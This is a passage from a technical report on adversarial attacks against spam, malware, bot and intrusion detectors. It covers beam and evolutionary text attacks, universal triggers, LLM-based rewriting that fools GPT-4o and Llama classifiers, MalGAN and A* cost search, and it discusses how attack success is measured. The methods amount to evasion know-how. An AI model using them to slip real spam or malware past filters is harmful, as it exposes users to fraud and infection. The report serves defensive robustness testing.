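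Greedy search can miss edits that work only in combination. Beam search keeps the b best partial solutions at each step and extends all of them. With a beam of 10, HotFlip needs about 50 classifier runs and 50 gradient computations to make five edits. Checking every substitution in the 160-character message would take about 760,000 runs. Beam search was clearly better than greedy search when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only confident misclassifications. When they required a confidence of 0.9, beam search still fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories.

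Evolutionary search keeps a population of altered texts. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) store each text as a list of replacements. Texts that come closer to a wrong label are more likely to become parents. A child inherits each of its parents' replacements with probability one half, and then a mutation changes one more word, using candidates that fit the four words on either side. The search ends when a text flips the label or the search reaches its generation limit.

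On film reviews, the evolutionary attack cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE, which also takes its replacements from BERT, cut it to 36.5%. On news topics, the evolutionary attack cut accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%, and BAE cut it to 81.6%. But the evolutionary attack changed 20.7% of the words in the film reviews and used 133 queries, while BAE changed 13.7% and used 63. The evolutionary attack also has no rule on part of speech or sentence similarity, so some of its advantage may come from a larger perturbation set, as with the comparison of TextFooler and GeneticAttack in the previous section. Its replacements include "per" for "the", and one Australian city for another, which turns a true news report into a false one. The paper also gives the population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code.

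### When greedy search is provably close to the best

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, treat an attack as the choice of a set S of at most m positions to change. Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that replacements at those positions can produce. Finding the best S is NP-hard, even for some simple classifiers. Greedy search nevertheless comes with a guarantee if f is submodular, which means that each change adds less, or at most the same, when other changes are already in place:

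f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y), whenever X is contained in Y and i is outside Y

Greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the largest possible increase in the score. Suppose that after some changes its score is still below the optimum by a gap g. Adding all m positions of the best set would close the gap. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of them alone must sum to at least g, so at least one gives g/m or more. Greedy search takes the largest gain available, so each step leaves at most a fraction (1 − 1/m) of the gap. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the initial gap remains, which is always below 1/e, or about 0.37. For m = 5, the guaranteed share of the largest possible increase is 67%.

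Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for two kinds of network. One is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over groups of neighbouring words. The proof requires that:

- the groups of words don't overlap;
- all weights in the last layer are zero or positive;
- the attacker uses only replacements that don't lower the response of any filter;
- the network has no dropout (randomly switching off units) and no softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities.

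The other is a recurrent network, which reads words in order, and its memory is a single number. Its weights must be positive and its activation function non-decreasing and concave, which excludes ReLU, one of the most common choices.

The toy filter shows why the softmax matters. Misspelling "free" lowers the spam score by 2.0 whether or not "prize" is already misspelled, so the score satisfies the condition. But misspelling "free" raises the probability of "not spam" by 0.38 (from 0.12 to 0.50) if it comes first, and by 0.44 (from 0.38 to 0.82) if "prize" is already misspelled. Because the change helps more after another misspelling, the probability violates the condition and the guarantee does not apply to it.

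Few classifiers in use meet these conditions. The recurrent network in the experiments by Lei and colleagues had 512 memory units rather than one. Even where the theorem holds, a set of changes that achieves 63% of the largest possible increase may leave the score below the threshold when the best set would cross it.

In the experiments, with up to 20% of the words changed, plain greedy search fooled a convolutional spam filter on 24.9% of test emails. A faster method that relied on the gradient alone fooled it on 3.4%. Lei and colleagues used the gradient to select five words, then tested combinations of replacements for them together. This method succeeded on 45.3% of the emails and took less than a third of the time greedy search did. Part of the difference is specific to their set-up, because they left 5% dropout on during the attack. The resulting noise could hide the small gain from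 changing a single word.

When the attack also reworded whole sentences, the filter's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 48.6%. The attacked emails include legitimate ones that the filter then classified as spam, and the paper prints an example. A tester should count these errors separately from spam that gets through.

### When only the label is visible

The searches above need a gradient or at least a score. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attacks classifiers that return only a label, within a small query budget. Like several earlier label-only methods, it begins by replacing random words with synonyms until the label flips, which produces a heavily altered text. It then restores as many original words as it can and looks for better versions.

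Earlier methods improve the text greedily, one position after another. LBA instead takes random steps. At each step it proposes another synonym at one of the changed positions and calculates an acceptance rate:

α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x | x′)] / [π(x) · g(x′ | x)])

Here x is the current text, x′ the proposed one, and g the probability of moving from one to the other. The function π is large for texts that change few words, stay close to the original and read fluently. It is also larger when the changes are at positions where earlier changes have often flipped the label. LBA queries the target only when a random draw falls below α, so it uses few queries on unpromising texts. Because LBA sometimes accepts a worse text, it can escape dead ends where a greedy search would get stuck.

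For BERT on Yelp reviews, with 200 queries per text, all the label-only methods had the same success rate, 97.13%, because they share a starting step, random replacement. They differed in how many words they changed. LBA changed 8.15%, the next best method 17.22% and a genetic algorithm 34.22%. TextFooler, which has access to scores, succeeded on 32.24% of reviews with the same budget and 80.08% with 600 queries. Hiding the scores therefore gave no protection in this comparison, although random replacement has an easier task because it starts with no limit on how many words it may change.

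LBA succeeded against a small variant of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, on 71.68% of short film reviews with 50 queries each and on 50.74% of Yelp reviews with 200 queries each. It had to change more words there, about a fifth of them. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label examples made against BERT. The volunteers gave the original label to 90.6% of long film reviews but only 70.4% of short ones, so some of the successes on short texts are probably not adversarial examples.

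### Phrases that work on many messages

All of these attacks run a new search for every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one phrase that works on nearly any text when added to the beginning or end. The idea resembles Lowd and Meek's good-word attacks. In the toy filter, adding "meeting" three times lowers the score of any message by 3.0.

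To find a phrase t for a neural network, Wallace and colleagues minimise the average loss for the wrong label ỹ over a set of texts x:

minimise over t the average of L(ỹ, f(t + x))

where t + x means the phrase followed by the text. The search starts with "the the the". It averages the gradient over a batch of texts, uses the HotFlip estimate to find promising replacements for each word, and runs a beam search over them. It needs white-box access while it looks for the phrase, but using the phrase later takes no access at all.

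The search found the phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" for a classifier of film reviews. Putting these words before positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy fell to 46% with a single word and to 13% with ten. The search excluded words with an obvious sentiment, since putting "awful" before a positive review would prove little.

Some triggers also fooled models that were not used in the search. One task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first, adding "nobody" to the start of the second reduced accuracy from 89.46% to 0.15% in a model used in the search, and from 90.88% to 0.50% in one that was not. But "nobody" can change the meaning of the second sentence, so "does not follow" may sometimes be the correct answer.

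*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can detect a nonsense string such as "zoning tapping fiennes", and searches for phrases that make sense. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already found triggers that fool classifiers and look natural to people. A test that uses only nonsense phrases is therefore little evidence of how a filter handles a trigger written as an ordinary sentence.

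### Rewriting the whole message

*DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017) was an early attempt to rewrite spam automatically. A neural network rewrote each message and received a reward for raising the filter's probability of "not spam" and for keeping the meaning. The network's input was only the first 30 tokens of each message. It learned to replace words that the filter associated with spam, and turned "get free life insurance quotes" into "get your online insurance quotes". But in the printed examples the probability of "not spam" stayed tiny, rising in one case from 0.00008 to 0.002, so the filter would still have blocked the messages.

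Large language models have made rewriting much more effective. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used several of them together against zero-shot classifiers, which are general language models that sort texts by following a written instruction, without training on labelled examples. One model explains why the target gave its answer, another turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite, a third writes it, and a fourth rates its similarity to the original. If the label has not changed or the similarity is too low, the models try again, for up to eight rounds. The attack needs to see only the target's label. A version that needs less computation gives a single model the same general instructions each time and leaves it to work out the changes.

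The targets were GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B, both from 2024, and each model also played the attacker against itself. The table shows the attack success rates:

| Task | Llama, cooperating models | Llama, single writer | GPT-4o, cooperating models | GPT-4o, single writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.5% | 74.0% | 51.5% | 25.3% |
| A second spam dataset | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.4% | 44.1% |
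| Hate speech | 98.9% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 92.0% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| False political claims | 100% | 100% | 65.5% | 63.1% |

An earlier attack asked a language model for typos, synonyms and paraphrases without telling it why the target had flagged the text. It succeeded on at most 1.15% of inputs, so feedback seems to matter a great deal. With GPT-4o, the cooperating models cost about $0.07 per input and the single writer $0.015. When GPT-4o did the rewriting and Llama was the target, the attack still succeeded on 53.1% of spam text messages. More than 80% of the successful spam text messages also fooled a classifier outside the search, although that classifier had missed about 10% of the unaltered spam.

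The higher figures for the single writer against Llama are misleading. Many of its rewrites were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, yet the similarity model, which was also Llama, scored them highly. Sultana and colleagues therefore recommend GPT-4o as the judge. They also found that hateful messages often became milder in the other rewrites, and that in spam the models tended to replace links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. A spam message without any way to respond may no longer be spam, and if the attacker puts the link back, the filter may catch it again. A tester using this kind of attack should define the perturbation set so that links and contact details can't change, restore any that are missing, and run the classifier again on the final message before counting a success.

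## Generating adversarial binary data

Like attacks on text, attacks on binary features search through combinations of changes. A word may have dozens of substitutes, but a binary feature has only one other value, so the attacker only has to decide which features to switch. This is easy against a linear classifier but hard against a neural network.

### Linear models

A linear classifier scores an app the way the toy spam filter scored a message, with weights wᵢ and a bias b:

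f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Suppose a linear classifier labels an app as malware when the app's score is 0 or more. Adding feature i (switching it from 0 to 1) raises the score by the feature's weight wᵢ, and removing it lowers the score by wᵢ. These effects don't depend on the other features, so the attacker can rank the permitted switches by how much each lowers the score and make them in that order.

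Take a detector with five features, weights +2, +1, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, and a bias of −0.5. A malicious app has the first two features, so its vector is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and its score is 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5.

| Step | Additions only | Score | Additions and removals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2.5 | | 2.5 |
| 1 | Add feature 3 | 1.0 | Remove feature 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Add feature 4 | 0.0 | Add feature 3 | −1.0 |
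| 3 | Add feature 5 | −0.5 | | |

When only additions are allowed, which is the usual way to make sure that the malware still works, the second switch brings the score to exactly 0. That score still counts as malware, so the attacker needs a third switch, one more than without this restriction.

Sorting finds the smallest number of switches, but not always the set with the lowest total penalty. Suppose that removing feature 1 has a penalty of 10 and every other switch has a penalty of 1. The two switches in the table then have a total penalty of 11. Adding feature 3, removing feature 2 and adding feature 4 also brings the score to −1.0, with a total penalty of 3.

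In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis, Melis and colleagues simulated such attacks on Drebin, an Android malware detector with a linear model. They also proved that no attack that flips K switches can lower the score by more than the sum of the K largest absolute weights. In the example, one switch can lower the score by at most 2, so no single switch can hide an app that scores 2.5.

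An attacker who doesn't know the weights has to estimate them. In one case that Demontis and colleagues consider, the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the features, and trains a surrogate classifier on other apps. An attacker who has only the features and some labelled apps can estimate each weight as the share of malicious apps that have the feature minus the share of harmless apps that have it. If 40% of malicious apps and 10% of harmless ones ask to send text messages, the estimated weight is +0.3. Demontis and colleagues call this a mimicry attack, because it makes malware look statistically like harmless apps. The estimate is cruder than one from a surrogate because it treats each feature separately, and so counts the same evidence twice when two features always occur together.

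### Saliency attacks on neural networks

In a neural network, the effect of a feature depends on which others are present, so a ranking of features made at the start becomes outdated as features are added. The attack by Grosse and colleagues therefore recomputes the gradient after every addition. It ranks the features it may still add by the gradient of the network's probability of "harmless" with respect to each feature, a ranking known as a saliency map, and adds the one with the largest positive gradient.

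The attack stops when the label flips, when it has added 20 features, or when no permitted feature has a positive slope. The limit of 20 keeps the changed app unremarkable, since malicious apps in the collection have 62 features on average and a quarter have more than 83.

Across 35 networks with different shapes and training mixes, the attack's success rate ranged from 35% to 84%, and the average number of additions per app ranged from 10.5 to 17.8. The most and least vulnerable networks had nearly the same accuracy on untampered apps, 94.75% and 93.95%, so that accuracy was almost useless for predicting which network would withstand the attack.

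The method requires the network's parameters, and its failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Two features may help only in combination, with neither having a positive slope on its own, and the attack then stops too early.

### Turning fractions back into bits

Another approach is to let an image attack change all the features by fractions, then round the result. Suppose an attack looks for the smallest change, measured as straight-line distance, that lowers the example's score from 2.5 to 0. It finds the vector (0.41, 0.71, 0.44, 0.29, 0.15). Rounding each number to the nearest bit gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which scores 0.5, so the detector still catches the app.

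Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, round the features one at a time. Their method starts from the original app and fully switches the feature that the attack moved furthest. If the label hasn't flipped, it goes on to the next feature. In the example, it removes feature 1 and then adds feature 3, which brings the score to −1.0.

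They tested this on 3,104 malicious Android apps with 10,000 yes/no features. One of the attacks was CW, a standard image attack that minimises the same straight-line distance. CW fooled an undefended network on 49.45% of the apps with the better of two older rounding rules, and on all of them with the new rule. On a network hardened with adversarial training and a second detector, the new rule raised the success rate from 8.25% to 36.82%. Only the rounding differed, so a low attack success rate on yes/no features is hard to interpret unless the tester reports the rounding rule.

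Rounding does less harm to attacks that change few features, because these leave fewer small fractions behind. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi therefore designed an attack that counts changed features while it optimises. An exact count moves in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so they replace it with

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.01, a full switch counts as 0.99, a change of 0.1 as 0.50 and a change of 0.01 as 0.01. Ten changes of 0.1 then count as 5, so the formula discourages spreading a change thinly over many features. Once the optimisation has settled, the attack also varies how far past the decision threshold it aims, to find a point that survives rounding. It needs the parameters of the detector and of any second detector, and doesn't guarantee the smallest possible number of switches.

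### Probabilities instead of bits

Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, optimise probabilities instead of the features themselves. Suppose an input has n features with d possible values each, where d = 2 for yes/no features. The attack gives every feature i its own list of d probabilities, πᵢ, and treats the adversarial example x′ as a random draw from these lists. It then looks for the probabilities that

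maximise the average of L(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, Σᵢ −log πᵢ(xᵢ) − ζ)

The first term is the loss, averaged over many draws. In the second, πᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that feature i keeps its original value, ζ is an allowance for changes, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it.

A random draw jumps from one value to another, so it has no slope for the gradient to follow. The attack replaces the draw with the Gumbel-softmax formula:

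x′ᵢⱼ = exp((log πᵢⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((log πᵢₖ + gₖ)/τ)

Here j and k run over the possible values, g is random noise, and τ is a temperature. The resulting fractions add up to 1. At a low temperature, one fraction is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the output nearly selects a single value. All the randomness is in g, so the gradient can pass through the formula to π. Yang and colleagues used the same method to train the networks in their text attack, whereas Xu and colleagues optimise a separate set of probabilities for each input.

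The penalty only approximates the number of changed features. A feature with a 50% chance of changing adds 0.69 to the sum and one with a 90% chance adds 2.30, although their expected numbers of changes are 0.5 and 0.9. Draws can also exceed the limit on changes or fail to flip the label, so a tester has to check each one for both problems. The method requires gradients from the target or a surrogate, and it isn't guaranteed to find the best attack.

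The probabilistic method's main advantage is speed when features have many possible values. Once an attacker has chosen five positions, testing every combination takes 2⁵ = 32 classifier runs for yes/no features, but 256⁵, or about 1.1 × 10¹², for bytes. Greedy search takes about 10 runs for yes/no features and 1,280 for bytes, but it may miss combinations. The number of steps in the probabilistic method depends on neither n nor d. When features are yes/no and the attacker can change only a few, though, trying every combination at the chosen positions takes few runs and is more thorough.

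Raw files fit the same general scheme. Each byte is a choice among 256 values, so the probabilities form a table with one row per position and 256 columns. The attacker optimises only the rows for positions that the perturbation set allows them to change. The report later covers byte-level attacks on a file-type classifier and attack policies trained with reinforcement learning, along with the training meant to stop them.

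### Finding the cheapest attack with a guarantee

Knowing an attacker's minimum cost is more useful to a tester than having one working example. Kulynych and colleagues compute this minimum by running A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, on their graph of permitted changes and their costs.

A* keeps a list of the versions it has found. For each one, it adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, then continues from the version with the lowest total. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first evasive version A* takes from the list is the lowest-cost evasive version in the graph.

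For a linear classifier where every switch costs 1, the bound is the score's distance from the threshold divided by the largest absolute weight. The example app's initial bound is 2.5/2 = 1.25. Removing feature 1 leaves a score of 0.5, for a total of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and adding feature 3 leaves a score of 1.0, for a total of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The search continues from the version without feature 1 and finds an evasive version at a cost of 2. Before accepting it, the search explores every version with a total below 2. None leads to a lower-cost evasion, so 2 is the minimum.

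Kulynych and colleagues applied this to a linear detector of automated Twitter accounts that was 88% accurate. They sorted each numerical feature into 20 ranges and counted a move to a neighbouring range as one change. The 41 bot accounts that the detector had caught in the test set needed an average of 2.2 changes to pass as human, and 3.9 to make the detector at least 75% confident that they were human. A* examined up to 32 times fewer versions than a search without the lower bound.

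Multiplying the bound by 5 made the search about 1,000 times faster, but the result is then guaranteed only to have at most five times the minimum cost. In the basic attack, every example the faster search found still had the minimum cost.

Computing a valid lower bound for a neural network takes a lot of computation. A faster estimate uses a linear approximation of the network around the current input, but it can be too high, which removes the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the changes in the graph, so an attacker who has an easier modification that the tester left out can evade the classifier with less effort.

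The adversarial examples that need the fewest changes lie just past the decision threshold. Kulynych and colleagues made examples against a linear detector and tried them on four other models trained on the same data. Those made to barely fool the detector fooled the other models 38% to 74% of the time, while those made to fool it with 75% confidence succeeded 84% to 100% of the time. A tester who attacks a surrogate and then tries the results on the real target should therefore aim for confident mistakes, even though these need more changes.

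### Networks that learn to generate attacks

All of these methods start a new search for each input. A generative adversarial network (GAN) can instead learn to produce attacks. A generator network produces examples and a second network judges them, and the two are trained against each other.

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, introduced MalGAN, which attacks a malware detector through its labels alone. The attacker has to know which features the detector uses, in this case whether a program calls each of 160 system functions. The method works as follows:

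1. The generator takes a malware vector m and ten random numbers, and outputs a vector o of 160 fractions. The random numbers let it produce different versions of the same malware.
2. Rounding o gives a vector of bits, o′. The altered malware is m′ = m OR o′, which has every feature that either vector has, so nothing disappears from the original.
3. The target detector labels the altered malware and a batch of harmless programs.
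4. A substitute detector, which is a surrogate in the form of a neural network, learns to reproduce those labels.
5. The generator learns to lower the substitute's probability of "malware".

Rounding in the last step would block the gradient, so the generator trains on max(m, o). Where m is 0, this equals o, the generator's fractional output, which the gradient can adjust. No gradient passes where m is 1, because the maximum is then always 1.

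Hu and Tan tried this on six kinds of detector, which caught between 92% and 96% of the unaltered test malware. When the attacker and the detector had the same training data, detection fell to between 0% and 0.19%. When they had separate training data, it fell to between 0% and 2.11%, with a decision tree catching the most.

Hu and Tan compare this favourably with the 40% to 84% success rates of Grosse and colleagues, but the two attacks had different perturbation sets. Grosse and colleagues allowed 20 additions, all from the manifest, whereas MalGAN's training objective does not penalise adding more features. The attack also needs the target to label many altered vectors, possibly about three million, because training makes up to 100 passes over the data with about 32,000 malware samples in each. After training, attacking new malware takes no queries. All of the results concern feature vectors,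 and Hu and Tan did not build working programs from them. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025), a successor, adds another detector to the training but still lets the generator only add features.

Many security classifiers also read tables that mix yes/no features with numbers and categories, where the data-integrity rules described earlier apply. In *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024) adapted four generative models for tables into attack generators and tested whether their output obeyed such rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) instead follows the gradient while enforcing the rules. It produced valid adversarial examples more successfully than the other gradient attacks it was compared with.

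### Network traffic and the value of a random baseline

Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared a generative network with two evolutionary methods and random changes. They used two public collections of network traffic records: NSL-KDD, a revised version of a 1999 collection, and UNSW-NB15, which contains more modern attacks.

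They first separated the features an attacker can change from those that must stay fixed. Changing the protocol, for example, would break the connection. That left 29 changeable features in NSL-KDD and 23 in UNSW-NB15. Most could only increase, because an attacker can add empty packets to a connection but can't safely take data away. Some pairs of rates also had to add up to 1.

The genetic algorithm resembled the evolutionary text attack described earlier, but it recombined and mutated the changeable features. Particle swarm optimisation moved 200 candidate versions through the feature space, steering each towards its own best version so far and the group's best. Both methods used the score of a combination of four classifiers as feedback. The random baseline raised up to 15 features by random amounts, tried this 250 times per record, and kept the best result.

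The table shows the share of malicious records that got past a classifier, averaged over eleven classifiers:

| Method | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 36.83% | 5.00% |
| Random changes | 58.31% | 63.17% |
| Particle swarm | 57.13% | 63.23% |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.92% | 73.71% |
| Generative network | 66.40% | 49.85% |

On UNSW-NB15, random changes did better than the generative network and almost exactly as well as the particle swarm. On NSL-KDD, they did slightly better than the particle swarm. The 49.85% alone would have made the generative network look like a strong attack, but most of the effect came from classifiers that almost any increase could fool. For example, a decision tree missed 0.14% of the unmodified UNSW-NB15 attacks and 99.53% of the randomly altered ones. The comparison also didn't limit the total size of a change, which helps random search.

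These figures include records that got past the classifier without any changes, so they are not attack success rates. This matters little for UNSW-NB15, but more than a third of the NSL-KDD attacks got through unchanged. Some changes made attacks easier to detect. For example, particle swarm optimisation reduced the share of NSL-KDD attacks that got past a gradient boosting classifier from 32.03% to 1.02%, because the changes were based on feedback from four other classifiers.

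### Synthetic fraud records

Lunga and Sreehari (2024), in *Undermining Image and Text Classification Algorithms Using Adversarial Attacks*, used generated data to attack models that detect bank account fraud. They call these models text classifiers, but the inputs are rows in a table, with categories such as employment status encoded as numbers. They trained three models based on decision trees and collected the 153 test records that all three misclassified, 139 of them labeled "fraud" and 14 "legitimate".

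They then produced more records like these in two ways. SMOTE, a method for enlarging a small class, creates a new record at a random point on the line between two similar records of the same class. It raised the number of legitimate records from 14 to 139. CTGAN, a generative network for tables, was trained on the 153 records and generated new ones. The three models' accuracy fell from 91% to 94% on the original test data to between 62% and 69% after the attack.

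The synthetic records are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because none was made by altering a particular input. Without an original x, there is no perturbation set, and we cannot say what an applicant would have had to change.

The true labels of the generated records are also unknown, because nobody submitted these applications. A SMOTE record inherits the label of the two records it lies between, and the labels of CTGAN's records presumably come from the model. A generated record labelled "fraud" that all three detectors classify as legitimate may therefore just have the wrong label. SMOTE also treats the code numbers as quantities. If codes 1 and 3 stand for two payment types, a point halfway between them is code 2, which is an unrelated third type.

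The fall in accuracy doesn't measure how well an attack works. Lunga and Sreehari chose the 153 records because the models had misclassified them, so similar records were bound to be difficult. An attack success rate counts only inputs that the classifier got right beforehand, which excludes all 153. The class balance also differed between the two test sets, which can change accuracy even if no record is altered. The first set had 2,008 records of one class and 1,992 of the other, and the second had 1,385 and 2,609.

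The starting data were themselves synthetic. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) created the dataset in *Turning the Tables* so that researchers could study fraud detection without exposing real customers. They added noise to real account applications, trained CTGAN on the result and published records that it generated. Lunga and Sreehari therefore trained one generative network on the output of another.

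The same dataset could support a better test, at least in feature space. Jesus and colleagues describe some features as coming directly from the applicant, such as employment status. Others are derived from what the applicant provides, such as whether a phone number is valid, or are counts across applications, such as how many came from the same postcode. A tester could start with fraudulent records that the detector catches, change only what the applicant controls and recalculate the features that depend on it. Each altered record could then be compared with its original, and it would still be fraudulent because giving a different employment status does not make a fraudulent application legitimate.

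## Measuring how far a classifier's performance falls

To measure the damage an attack does, a tester compares the classifier's answers on the same inputs before and after it. The order of work is:

1. Run the classifier on untouched inputs and record its clean accuracy, separately for harmful and harmless ones.
2. Set aside the harmful inputs that it already gets wrong.
3. Attack the rest, with the perturbation set and query budget fixed beforehand.
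4. Check that each successful example keeps its true label, and count it as a failure if it doesn't.
5. Report the attack success rate, the accuracy under attack, and the number of edits and queries.
6. Report the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags at the same threshold.

Suppose a malware detector catches 950 of 1,000 malicious files. The tester attacks those 950, and the detector still catches 190 of them, so 760 get through:

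attack success rate = 760 / 950 = 80%

detection under attack = 190 / 1,000 = 19%

Detection under attack is the accuracy under attack on malicious files. It includes the 50 files that the detector missed even before the attack, which the attack success rate leaves out. Given the clean accuracy, either figure can be calculated from the other: accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), here 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19.

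Suppose the detector also flags 90 of 9,000 harmless files, a false alarm rate of 1%. Before the attack, 950 of its 1,040 alarms are real, or 91%. Afterwards only 190 of 280 are, or 68%, although the detector still flags the same 90 harmless files. The false alarm rate also helps identify detectors that seem robust only because they flag too many files. A detector that flags every file has perfect detection under any attack, but its false alarm rate is 100%.

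When few of the inputs are harmful, a classifier's overall accuracy can stay high even if an attack makes it miss all of them. The DistilBERT spam model that Hummel and colleagues trained was right on 98.75% of 558 test messages, but only 71 of these were spam, and it missed five. If an attack had made it miss the other 66 as well, it would have caught no spam, but its accuracy would still have been 86.9%.

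### Small print that changes the result

Published figures often differ because researchers divide by different totals. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, give two formulas for the attack success rate, one dividing by all test inputs and the other by only those classified correctly before the attack. Their BERT model classified 48 of 100 sentences correctly, and TextFooler fooled it on 45 of those 48. The success rate is 45% by the first formula and 93.75% by the second, which they report. Salman and colleagues put the false alarm rate of one commercial text filter at 64.96% in a table and 31.14% in their discussion. Dividing by all messages instead of only the harmless ones gives the lower figure.

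An evaluation also needs a rule for counting inputs that produce no answer. Some language models refuse to respond to certain texts, and *PivotAttack* (2026) leaves these texts out of its results. Someone testing a spam filter built on such a model should count refusals separately, because the software around the model determines whether a refused message reaches the inbox.

A result from only a few test inputs is nearly worthless. Gidatkar and colleagues call the RoBERTa model completely resilient because BERT-Attack had a 0% success rate against it, but they attacked only seven sentences. An attack that works 35% of the time would still fail on all seven in about one test out of 20. After 100 failures in a row, the same reasoning would put the highest plausible success rate at about 3%.

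The average number of edits or queries has a similar weakness if it covers only successful attacks. Suppose an attack fools a filter on three messages, with one, two and three edits, and fails on two others. The successful attacks average two edits. If the filter improves so that only the one-edit attack still works, the average falls to one, even though the filter is now harder to fool. The median over all attacked messages, with each failure ranked above every success, avoids this problem. It is three edits before the improvement, and afterwards the attack fails on the median message.

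Comparing classifiers raises a further problem, because a detector that catches only obvious malware is then attacked only on obvious malware. McFadden and colleagues attacked only apps that all seven of their detectors caught, so every detector was tested on the same apps. But the detectors' misclassification rate on malware from 2022 was 63.8%, so most of it was left out of the test. When they counted an app as malware only if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, instead of two, this rate fell to 46.9%, while the success rate of their attack rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. An attack's success rate can therefore rise even as detectors get better at catching unmodified malware, so it needs to be reported with the misclassification rate on unmodified malware.

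### How much of the gap training closes

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. To judge whether it worked, the later sections use one ratio, the accuracy under attack regained by training divided by the accuracy the attack had taken away:

gap closed = (R₁ − R₀) / (C₀ − R₀)

C₀ is the classifier's clean accuracy before adversarial training, and R₀ and R₁ are its accuracy under attack before and after that training. To measure R₁, the tester has to run the attack again on the retrained classifier, because replaying the old adversarial examples would only test whether the classifier has learned those examples.

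In the malware example, the attack lowered the detector's performance by 95 − 19 = 76 percentage points. The table extends the example with invented results for the retrained detector. A held-out attack is a kind of attack that the tester leaves out of training to see whether robustness carries over to it.

| | Before training | After training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, untouched files | 95% | 93% | |
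| Detection, attack used in training | 19% | 76% | 57/76 = 75% |
| Detection, held-out attack | 30% | 43% | 13/65 = 20% |

The 75% does not show that the detector now misses 20 more untouched files in every 1,000, or that most of the protection disappears when the attacker does something new, so both figures have to accompany it. The ratio is also unreliable when the attack did little damage. If performance falls by two points on 300 test messages, the whole gap is six messages, and a different outcome on two of them would change the result by a third.

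Hummel and colleagues reduced every image to 16 shades of grey before classification, which raised accuracy under the twenty-step attack at ε = 0.15 from 32.47% to 46.56%. Clean accuracy was 98.63%, so the reduction recovered 14.09 of the 66.16 points lost to the attack, or 21% of the gap. The gain stayed between 14.08 and 14.60 points when they repeated the test with five random starting points, which rules out luck. But the attack did not take the reduction into account when it made its images, so the reduction would probably close less of the gap against an attacker who knew about it.

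### Curves instead of a single budget

All of these figures depend on how much the attacker may change. Suppose two spam filters face the same attack, with the following success rates:

| Characters the attack may change | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0% | 10% | 30% | 80% | 100% |
| Filter B | 0% | 35% | 45% | 50% | 55% |

A tester who allows five changes will prefer filter A, and one who allows twenty will prefer filter B. A curve of success against budget shows both. With n inputs classified correctly before the attack, it is

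F(k) = (number of those inputs that some allowed change of size k or less can fool) / n

*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) uses a curve of this kind, where the budget is the share of a text that the attacker may write. It summarises the curve by the average success rate, which is the area under the curve divided by the range of budgets, and by the smallest budget at which the curve has made half its total rise. For filter A these are 42.5% and 15 characters, and for filter B 39.4% and 5 characters. The areas are close even though the filters fail in very different ways, so the area can't replace the curve. The area also changes if the tester stops at ten characters instead of twenty.

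An attack that looks for the smallest successful change gives the whole curve of success rate against budget in one run. The tester sorts the inputs by the number of changes each needed and counts how many fall within each budget. According to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), the result is still an estimate, because the attack may miss a smaller change that works. The true success rate at any budget may therefore be higher than measured, but not lower.

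In the image experiment, the difference between the one-step and twenty-step attacks depended heavily on the budget. At ε = 0.02, accuracy was 97.67% under the one-step attack and 97.58% under the twenty-step attack. At ε = 0.20, it was 27.89% and 6.02%. A tester who looked only at the small budget would conclude that the two attacks are equally strong. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that published attacks are also hard to compare because some are measured by their success rate at a fixed budget and others by the median size of the change.

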